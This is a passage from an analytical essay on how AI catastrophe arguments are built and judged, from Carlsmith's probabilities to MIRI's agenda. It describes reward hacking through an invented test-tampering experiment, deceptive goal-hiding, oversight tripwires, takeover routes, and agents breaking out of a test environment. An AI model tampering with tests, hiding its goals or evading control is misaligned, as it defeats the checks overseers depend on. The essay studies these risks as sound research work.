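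Small changes to the estimates compound when they are multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the overall probability from 5.1% to 12.0%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Two people could therefore each be within ten points of Carlsmith on every claim, yet one would think the catastrophe more than six times as likely as the other. When Carlsmith used his own low-end and high-end figures, he got about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

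In May 2022 he added a note saying that his total had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six claims, so readers cannot tell which he had come to think more likely, even though he used numbers mainly to show where people disagree. He also warns that he discusses AI risk mostly with people who already worry about it, and that this probably colours his judgment.

Carlsmith therefore meets half of Cowen's demand. He states his assumptions explicitly, but he reaches the 40% for the third claim by weighing arguments, whereas *R* is estimated by counting cases. His pathway also becomes less detailed towards the end of the argument. He spends pages explaining the mechanism behind the third claim, but for the fifth he says that a struggle between civilisation and misaligned systems is hard to analyse in any detail because it involves so many actors and feedback loops.

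Still, others can examine the steps one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's and made some of them more concrete. One of these more concrete claims is that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use. Researchers can look for that awareness in a particular system, which they cannot do for "existential risk".

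### Too much detail, or too little?

Holden Karnofsky's complaint was almost the opposite of Cowen's. The third objection in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute was that the institute's scenario was more specific than it looked, and also more conjunctive, meaning that many separate things all had to be true.

The Institute was working on a theory of "Friendly" AI, a way to give a vastly superhuman machine goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky thought this theory would matter only if such a machine arrived in a sudden jump. Computers already beat people in a growing number of fields. Specialised tools might change the world so much before the machine arrived that any theory written beforehand would be useless, and he compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the computer existed. Programmers might also find that they could not separate intelligence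 from friendliness. As far as he could tell, people could judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

This objection applies more to the research than to the danger. AI could advance gradually, make every theory from 2012 obsolete, and still end in catastrophe. In the same critique, Karnofsky also complained that the Institute's arguments were too vague to rebut properly. That is consistent with calling the scenario too specific, because an argument can depend on many unstated conditions.

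Adding a condition to a story can never make it more probable. "AI kills everyone" is at least as likely as "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus in 2031". But people could start investigating the second claim now, by asking what such a virus would require and which laboratories could make it. A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 will almost certainly get details wrong, but its specificity also lets readers notice the errors. Critics can therefore reasonably ask for detail and also insist that proponents become less confident in the whole story as details accumulate. Carlsmith seems to have had this concern about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

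Splitting a claim into steps can also make the overall probability estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, and ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. They may also forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. The fifth claim, for example, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage. That world would look very different from today's, and someone who pictures today's world will probably underestimate the claim's probability.

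Carlsmith replies that not splitting a claim into premises is also risky, because it hides how many things have to be true. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six-step version and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

When Carlsmith first posted the report, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger objected in a comment that a 5% risk meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen before 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Whether 95% is a lot depends on what someone would expect without the argument. People are rightly more than 95% confident that most six-step stories about the future are false. Bensinger's objection works only if there is already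 some reason to expect trouble from machines more capable than people, and Carlsmith's six steps are just one way it could happen.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly complains that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks how likely a catastrophe is, while the reviewer would start from the goal of reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. MIRI's Nate Soares had said the risk is more naturally disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

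The more closely the routes to catastrophe are linked, the less their number matters. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 40%. If all ten depend on the same few conditions and so always happen together, the total stays at 5%. The real routes to an AI catastrophe share at least one condition, because they all require someone to build sufficiently capable systems. On Carlsmith's first estimate, that alone would cap the total at 65%. A proponent who says that many routes lead to the same end therefore has to say which conditions they share. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside his six claims. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, or in which a misaligned system does its damage without seeking power.

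### Other ways to specify a pathway

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two routes to catastrophe, neither of which needs the sudden jump that Karnofsky doubted. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force could drive down reported crime without making anyone safer. As AI systems run more of society this way, the measures drift away from what people care about, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second route, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to gain influence. These systems cooperate until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, makes cooperation no longer worthwhile, and then many of them fail at once.

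Christiano gives mechanisms without dates or probabilities. His first route suggests an early warning sign, a growing gap between official measures and what people want. But that gap has other causes too, and officials were gaming statistics long before AI. His second route would give less warning.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity would survive rather than how a catastrophe would happen. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two main ways each could be false.

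- The first premise fails if the science proves too hard, or if humanity bans the research.
- The second fails if powerful systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do.

Cappelen and his co-authors treat these as four layers of protection, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, that is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is about 66%. The pessimist's estimate of destruction is then 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper attaches that figure to the chance of survival, but the two estimates of survival differ only by a factor of about three.)

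They use the model to argue that confident optimism is unreasonable. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did, in order to keep the risk at or below 5%. Every layer also has problems. A ban needs competing countries to agree when each would gain by continuing development. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches that can fail. Even a set of harmless systems might not stay harmless, because developers would respond to their success by building stronger ones.

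This exercise is useful for anyone who has only criticised stories of doom. But much of the force of the argument about oversight comes from its time frame of a few thousand years. A constant 0.1% annual risk of fatal failure would come to about 5% over fifty years and about 95% over three thousand. The survival estimates therefore cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also choose not to discuss how AI systems would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, a virus or gradual economic displacement, which is the process Cowen asked to see.

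The layers that Cappelen and colleagues describe affect what people should work on. Suppose that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of those gets past the same tool and destroys humanity. If a ban is humanity's best chance of survival, preventing small accidents could be counterproductive, and they suggest that safety advocates should also prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban. They don't claim that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing one may barely change the chance of a ban. Someone who has more confidence in alignment or oversight would have little use for this advice.

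*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) borrows the idea of failure-mode analysis from engineering, where people list the ways a machine can fail and the barriers that should stop each failure. The paper estimates no probabilities. It distinguishes between evidence about existing systems, extrapolation to future ones, and claims about the final outcome. For instance, researchers have shown that a system can go wrong when its developers specify its goal badly, but this does not give a probability of extinction.

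A pathway to catastrophe could have one of three final outcomes: everyone dies, civilisation collapses and can never be rebuilt, or people survive but permanently lose any real say in the future. Extinction needs the most explaining because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so even a worldwide collapse would not kill everyone without some further cause. Permanent loss of influence may not need a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back.

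Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three final outcomes after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 95%, so catastrophes contribute 0.5 percentage points to the total chance of a final outcome. If there were also a 2% chance of a gradual, permanent loss of influence without a catastrophe, the total would be 2.5%, and most of it would come from the gradual loss. Carlsmith's fourth claim, which specifies a trillion dollars of damage, mostly leaves out gradual losses of this kind.

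The failure-mode analysis is the most careful of these accounts about what evidence for one step does and doesn't establish. It is also the least committed, because it sets out what an argument for each arrow would have to show but omits operational detail by design. This makes it closer to a template for others to fill in than to a forecast that could be wrong.

### Where are the weakest links?

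In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, looks for holes in the argument. She reduces it to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be terrible for people, and such systems would be able to take control. For each hole, she describes what the world might look like if it mattered, so sceptics also have claims that could prove false.

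Her first doubt is about goals. A system that maximised utility would have reason to control everything that affected its goal. But no physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculations are intractable, and many useful systems may not come close. An AI system could make strategic plans to keep Walmart profitable without considering how to take over the world for that purpose. Customers might prefer such a system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

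Grace also pictured a future in which most demand would be for systems such as image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That future now looks less likely because companies are building agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026. Her distinction between pursuing a task and maximising a goal still holds, since an agent can break rules to finish an assigned task without having a wider goal.

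Her second doubt is about how bad the goals would be. People's values differ, so a future run by an AI system whose values differed slightly from someone's own might be no worse for them than one run by other people. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI systems trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose.

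The comparison is a good reply to the worry that an AI system could not learn what people value, but a weaker reply to the worry that it would learn this and pursue something else, because a system could understand human values without being motivated to act on them. Grace recognises one version of this problem, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on its own. If that happens, she says, its values could be almost anything. She also points out that a system with only short-term goals would have little reason to take over the world, just as a person who wants to win their current chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money for better chess software.

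Grace's third doubt is whether intelligence brings that much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and shared, and from better ways of working together. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann involved, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So an AI system somewhat more capable than one person should not outdo a whole society. It might not even keep the money it earned, since its owners would collect it.

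This is a strong objection to stories in which a single clever machine quickly takes over. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than people. Her comparison with von Neumann does not cover the case Cappelen and colleagues describe, in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and control weapons. The power of those systems would depend on how much people had given them, and people might decide not to give them much.

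Grace's second and third doubts apply mainly to Carlsmith's third and fifth claims, the two he gave a probability of only 40%. If evidence made either of them certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his total would rise from about 5% to about 13%. Making the second claim certain would only raise it to about 6%. Researchers can at least begin to study the third claim by training systems and looking at what they pursue. The fifth is harder to study because it depends on how governments and companies would respond to a disaster larger than any AI has caused so far.

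## What would a credible research agenda have to show?

Cowen asked for a model, Andreessen asked for a hypothesis that could fail, and Karnofsky doubted that the work was making anyone safer. Each wanted part of what a research agenda needs, but no single source lists all the parts. The seven requirements below are therefore a synthesis, drawing on Lakatos, engineering hazard analysis, ordinary experimental practice, and the advice that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give machine learning researchers about choosing safety problems.

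### Seven requirements

1. A named failure mechanism. Engineers call a particular way in which a system might fail a failure mode. "AI might turn against us" does not describe one. "Training rewards passing the tests, so the system learns to edit the tests" does, and people can look for it. They don't have to wait for an accident first. Engineers mostly analyse hazards before they start developing a product, according to *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), from Carnegie Mellon University.
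2. A measurable early sign. The mechanism should produce something that people can measure while the damage is still small. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more tractable if researchers have measurable benchmarks for it and are making progress on them. Without a measure, nobody can tell whether a year of work achieved anything.
3. A prediction that rival views do not share. This comes from Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). One of his favourite examples was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return. Without Newton, an astronomer might have noticed a rough pattern but could not have been so exact. For AI risk, the main rival view is that misbehaving AI systems are ordinary faulty software.
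4. A control condition, meaning a comparison run that differs only in the suspected cause. An AI system that does something alarming might have done the same thing without the supposed cause.
5. An intervention whose effect people can measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that researchers should also measure whether the intervention makes the system more capable in general. More accurate image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images. A method that improves both together may add nothing to safety beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.
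6. An argument that results carry over to stronger systems. A result from a current system matters to long-term risk arguments only if there is some reason to expect the same behaviour, or the same remedy, to persist in more capable ones.
7. A result that would make researchers drop the approach. It is fairer to ask this of a particular approach, such as a training method, than of the whole claim that AI is dangerous. Researchers should name the result before they start, because almost any result is easy to explain away afterwards.

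A named mechanism would partly answer the missing-pathway charge. To answer the missing-test charge, researchers need early signs, distinctive predictions and results that could lead them to abandon an approach. To answer the missing-agenda charge, they need an intervention that works and a reason to think it will keep working. Different projects can do different parts of this, with one team measuring a problem and another trying to fix it, as long as the agenda as a whole covers everything.

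### Igniting the atmosphere

Some of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. They had a specific mechanism in mind, in which the bomb would heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse when they collided. The fusion would release more energy, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world.

In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it heats each new layer faster than the layer loses energy, mainly as radiation. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, which physicists express as a target area in units called barns. The three assumed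 two barns, although the measured value for neutrons hitting nitrogen never exceeded about an eighth of a barn. Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

This fear met two of the requirements unusually well. It had a precise mechanism, and a single comparison between gains and losses could give people a reason to drop it. The physicists needed no intervention because the danger turned out not to exist. They were still not certain. They noted that the safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had a poor experimental basis. Their paper came out a year after the first bomb test, though Konopinski and Teller had apparently written a report in 1943. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would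 need about twenty times its actual amount of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and the bomb would have to be equivalent to 20 million megatons of TNT.

AI researchers cannot copy this method, because nobody has an equation for predicting from a training procedure what the resulting system will pursue. Konopinski and his colleagues could also assume the worst about nitrogen and still get a reassuring answer, but anyone who assumes that a superintelligence has hostile goals, hides them and outwits everybody has already assumed the catastrophe. Researchers who start from a milder assumption have to justify it, which usually takes evidence about real systems.

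### Deflecting an asteroid

Asteroid defence comes closer to meeting all seven requirements. The mechanism is a collision, and the early sign is an orbit that will bring the asteroid to Earth. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed the target. It had found 24% by 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, and 44% after twenty years, according to *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. But astronomers can estimate how many of these objects exist, so they know roughly how far behind NASA is.

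NASA has also tested an intervention, by deliberately crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid that orbits a larger one, in September 2022. Beforehand, NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit. Two weeks after the crash, NASA (2022) announced that this time had fallen from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes, give or take 2 minutes. The orbit before the crash served as the control, since nothing else was likely to shorten it by half an hour in those two weeks.

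Predicting what would happen to a different asteroid is harder. Debris flying off Dimorphos added to the push, and the size of that effect depends on an asteroid's composition and strength. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since found a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, which is now tumbling. Hera will also measure the asteroid's mass. In Business Today's *NASA’s asteroid crash test left a crater*, Simon Green, a scientist on the mission, explains that this would help predict the effect of hitting another asteroid. So researchers still had to study whether the result applies to other asteroids, even after a test that beat its target more than 25 times over.

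Planetary defence researchers had a suitable object to test on. Dimorphos is 151 metres across, which is in the size range that Congress told NASA to look for, and it was never going to hit Earth. AI researchers have no equivalent, because alignment research is trying to produce a superintelligence that people know to be harmless. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which an asteroid can't do.

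### A worked example with reward hacking

Reward hacking is a good test case for the requirements because its mechanism is easy to state. The experiment here and its results are invented.

A team wants to know whether a flawed grader teaches AI models to tamper with tests. In each run, the team trains a fresh copy of the same small model to repair software. Some runs use the flawed grader, which rewards the model whenever the tests pass, even if the model has edited them. The rest use a sound grader, which runs its own version of the tests that the model cannot change, so tampering earns nothing. After training, every model gets the same new repair job. It can edit the tests for this job too, and a log records every change it makes.

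The team then tests an intervention by training another 500 copies with the flawed grader and a second program that withholds the reward when it finds edited tests.

| Training | Runs | Runs with tampering | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed grader | 500 | 60 | 12% | 9–15% |
| Sound grader | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1–4% |
| Flawed grader with intervention | 500 | 15 | 3% | 2–5% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well.

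The mechanism is that training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including editing the tests if a flawed grader rewards it. The early sign is the number of test edits in the log, which the team can count long before anyone relies on the software.

The sound grader is the control. The flawed grader raised the rate of tampering by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 13, and chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. Since the two groups differed only in the grader, the team can conclude that the flaw caused most of the tampering, though about 10 of the 60 cases would probably have happened anyway. This conclusion depends on having trained 500 separate copies with each grader. If the team had trained one copy with each grader and given each 500 jobs, it could conclude from the same totals only that those two copies behaved differently, since one might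 have picked up the habit by chance during training.

The results are also evidence against the view that the models edited the tests out of confusion, since the grader used in training should then have made little difference. But the models might have learned a narrow trick for one kind of test, or they might have acquired a lasting goal of getting high scores. These two explanations fit the results equally well, because both predict more tampering after training with the flawed grader. To distinguish them, the team could give the models a job with no tests to edit but some other way of cheating, such as forging a record of finished work. Only the lasting goal clearly predicts that models trained with the flawed grader would cheat more on this job too.

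The experiment is strong evidence about the flawed grader. But many people who dismiss the long-term danger of human extinction would also expect such a grader to produce more tampering, so the result should barely change anyone's belief in that danger.

The intervention cut tampering by 75%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 86%. It removed 45 of the 50 extra cases that the flawed grader seems to have caused. The remaining difference from the sound grader, 15 cases against 10, could be due to chance, so the team cannot tell whether any of the extra tampering is left. The team also cannot conclude that cheating in general fell by 75%, because a model could leave the tests alone and write a program that recognises them and prints the expected answers, which would not appear in the log as tampering. The team should also check how many repairs the models completed, because a model that gives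 up on hard jobs would also tamper less.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. If a system fails with probability *f*, it has −log<sub>10</sub>(*f*) nines, so a system that works 99% of the time has two and one that works 99.9% has three. The intervention took the models from 0.9 nines to 1.5, a real improvement but far short of what anyone would want where a single failure could be permanent. Even if the team had seen no tampering in 500 runs, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million jobs.

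The team can meet the requirement about dropping an approach by writing down two limits in advance, as NASA did with its 73 seconds. It might agree to abandon its explanation if the flawed grader raised tampering by less than five percentage points, and the intervention if it cut tampering by less than half. Both met their limits here, since each 95% interval was entirely above the limit.

The team has not met the sixth requirement, an argument that the results carry over to stronger systems. All 1,500 runs used copies of one small model. A stronger model might find edits that the second program misses, or behave well whenever it suspects someone is keeping a log. More runs would make the estimate for the small model more precise without addressing either possibility. The team would need evidence about how tampering changes with capability, and some reason to expect the pattern to continue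 beyond the systems it has tested.

### Do these standards rule out early conceptual work?

Researchers have to describe a problem before they can measure it, and that experiment depended on the earlier idea that a system might exploit its reward. Such descriptions come without controls or interventions, so a funder who insisted on all seven requirements from the start would have rejected the early work, and later researchers might have had nothing to test.

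Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a related objection, that it is "simplistic" to require researchers to show that all their work reduces risk directly. Accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, such as pressure from competitors or operators who have learned to ignore alarms. Someone who makes a safety feature cheaper may prevent accidents without being able to say which ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If that holds for AI, researchers who wait until they can measure everything may be too late to influence most of those decisions.

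The history of science also gives some reason for patience. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom contradicted itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lakatos thought scientists were right to persist in both cases.

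These examples are less helpful to a funder than they look, because people chose them knowing how they turned out. The same patience would have justified continuing the search for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Lakatos also set no deadline for abandoning a programme. He thought a degenerating programme could always recover, so a funder can use his account to judge that a programme looks unhealthy, but not that it is finished.

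A better reply is to hold early work to a weaker standard, under which researchers have to say what would count as progress but don't need a control or a working intervention. The Copernicans could have met this standard, because they knew what they should eventually see in the sky and that they needed better instruments to see it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could meet it without any experiment of their own, because they had identified the two quantities to compare.

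In AI risk research, progress might mean defining tampering clearly enough that two people working separately would sort the same hundred examples in nearly the same way. It might also mean finding a proof that settles a problem the researchers named in advance, or making a vague worry precise enough for another team to measure. The researchers should say roughly how long they expect this to take, so that a funder can tell a slow start from a failure.

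Researchers can abuse even this weaker standard by choosing easy milestones. A group could meet every target it set itself by proving theorems about idealised machines, without learning anything about the systems companies build. The group therefore also has to explain how each milestone would help with a failure that could happen in a real system.

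## Why did the first research agenda fail to convince its funders?

In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and Singularity Institute supporter who had helped create Skype. Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make advanced AI "friendly". Tallinn answered that its main contribution was pointing out the problem, according to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He also wanted to see tools, such as "tripwires" that an AI system would not notice beforehand and that would shut it down if it strayed from normal behaviour.

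Karnofsky wanted a way to judge whether this team could build such things, so he suggested that it sell by-products, such as speech recognition or translation software. If its researchers had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to make something useful along the way, and customers would find out whether they could. Tallinn disagreed. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared himself to someone looking for a cure for a terminal disease, who would not require the cure to have other uses.

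That is a good reason to want a cure, but Karnofsky was asking whether these researchers were likely to find one. In terms of the earlier formula, Tallinn was talking about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and Karnofsky about *r*, the share of that probability the research would remove. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei said the bomb might look nothing like what they imagined and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

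### Tools and agents

Karnofsky published his review of the institute a year later. He asked readers to suppose that it had finished its theory, built an AI system with goals it believed to be friendly, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still thought that switching the system on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, which nobody would get with a superintelligence, and Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai pointing out that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that define security wrongly.

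Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software, so people could use a very capable tool to study safety and run experiments before anyone built an agent. But he had also told Tallinn that a sufficiently good tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

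He also had doubts about the institute as an organisation. It published little, had few clear goals to be judged against, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its whole budget was $541,080. He advised donors to save their money for other work on existential risk.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted much of it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered clearly in writing. But he defended the lack of quick feedback, since nobody can check a thirty-year forecast every few months. He also argued that tools would not be enough, because even if six teams were careful to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

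Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched a short program that went through every possible action, predicted the result, and reported the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can go through every action. It has to search selectively, and for hard problems it may have to invent new search methods. Computer scientists needed decades of research to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that could outperform them on such problems would have to do original research.

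Reporting the answer is also harder than it seems. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions that no person could read. Designers might therefore reward the tool for predictions that its users understand and that come true. One reader gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

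Both sides were partly right. Most people first used language models much like Karnofsky's tools, which answer questions and leave the decisions to the user. But Tallinn had warned in 2011 that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program. Developers have since done much the same, with software that carries out a model's suggestions and reports back the results. Yudkowsky's claim that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent has less support. The methods that made language models useful came mostly from ordinary machine learning and drew little on his institute's theory.

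### Highly reliable agent design

The institute became MIRI in 2013 and soon had a written agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that nobody should trust a superintelligence just because it had behaved well in tests. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A designer working from a simplified model of the circuit would not have expected this result.

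Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their example of what theory can do. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw a tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the ends. No computer can draw the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general, and called this part of the agenda highly reliable agent design. It had four main research problems.

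- **Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner.** In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every world a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. In the standard version, a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times its weight. But this predictor watches the world from outside. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, and a system designed on Solomonoff's assumption might, as Yudkowsky put it, drop an anvil on its own head.
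- **Decision theory.** Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get $3 each if both do and $1 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will choose the same way, so the only possible results are $3 and $1. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that recognised this, and that also covered a copy written in another programming language, or one that matched only 98% of the time.
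- **Uncertainty about logical facts.** Standard probability theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can have the complete plans of a complicated marble machine and still not know which chute the marble will come out of, because working it out would take too long.
- **Trust in stronger successors.** An AI system that builds a more capable one cannot check every future decision of its successor, since it would then have to be just as capable itself. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Kurt Gödel's work shows why this is difficult, because a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A system that relies on formal proof therefore can't easily certify a successor that reasons the same way.

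### What did logical induction prove?

MIRI's best-known result on the third problem is *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30%. A reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slower process proves theorems one after another. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks only a limited amount of money can make an unlimited profit by trading at those prices.

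Suppose the reasoner is pricing a long series of statements, each of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about very distant digits. Suppose also that no fast program can predict these digits and that about one in ten is a 7. If the reasoner kept its price at 5 cents, a trader could buy a share in every statement and gain about 5 cents a share on average, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents. If a fast program could spot a pattern in the digits, a trader could profit from that too, and the reasoner would have to learn the pattern, often long before anyone proved the individual statements.

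Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an ordinary computer program can meet this condition. The program works through a list of all possible traders, caps what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Such prices always exist because traders' orders are required to change smoothly as prices change. In the long run, such a reasoner's probabilities are consistent with one another, and it learns to be accurate about its own current probabilities.

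The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run. A reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for the first trillion days and still qualify as a logical inductor. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem is about belief, so it does not show what a system should do, what it will pursue, or whether a neural network reasons in a similar way.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked how a limited reasoner could assign probabilities to logical statements, and said that nobody yet knew which desirable properties were even possible. *Logical Induction* largely settled this question, which MIRI had named in advance, so it did well by the weaker standard suggested earlier for early conceptual work. But that standard also requires researchers to explain how a milestone would help with a failure in a real system.

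### What the funder concluded

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. That year it gave MIRI $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from 2015 and 2016, and sent them to seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers.

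The reviews gave Open Philanthropy the impression that this research could do little to reduce the risk compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion "particularly tentative". According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, there was a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, all the most capable AI systems rely on deep learning. Open Philanthropy still made the grant, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early and partly to increase the supply of researchers.

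Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the work, but ended up with a simple one. The argument was that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system after a certain point, when even small design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will probably make many such mistakes.

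Dewey noted that this case did not depend on any specific way a system might fail. It was an argument for basic science, and he thought basic science had an outstanding record, citing Einstein and Turing among other examples. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he thought mature research of this kind had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

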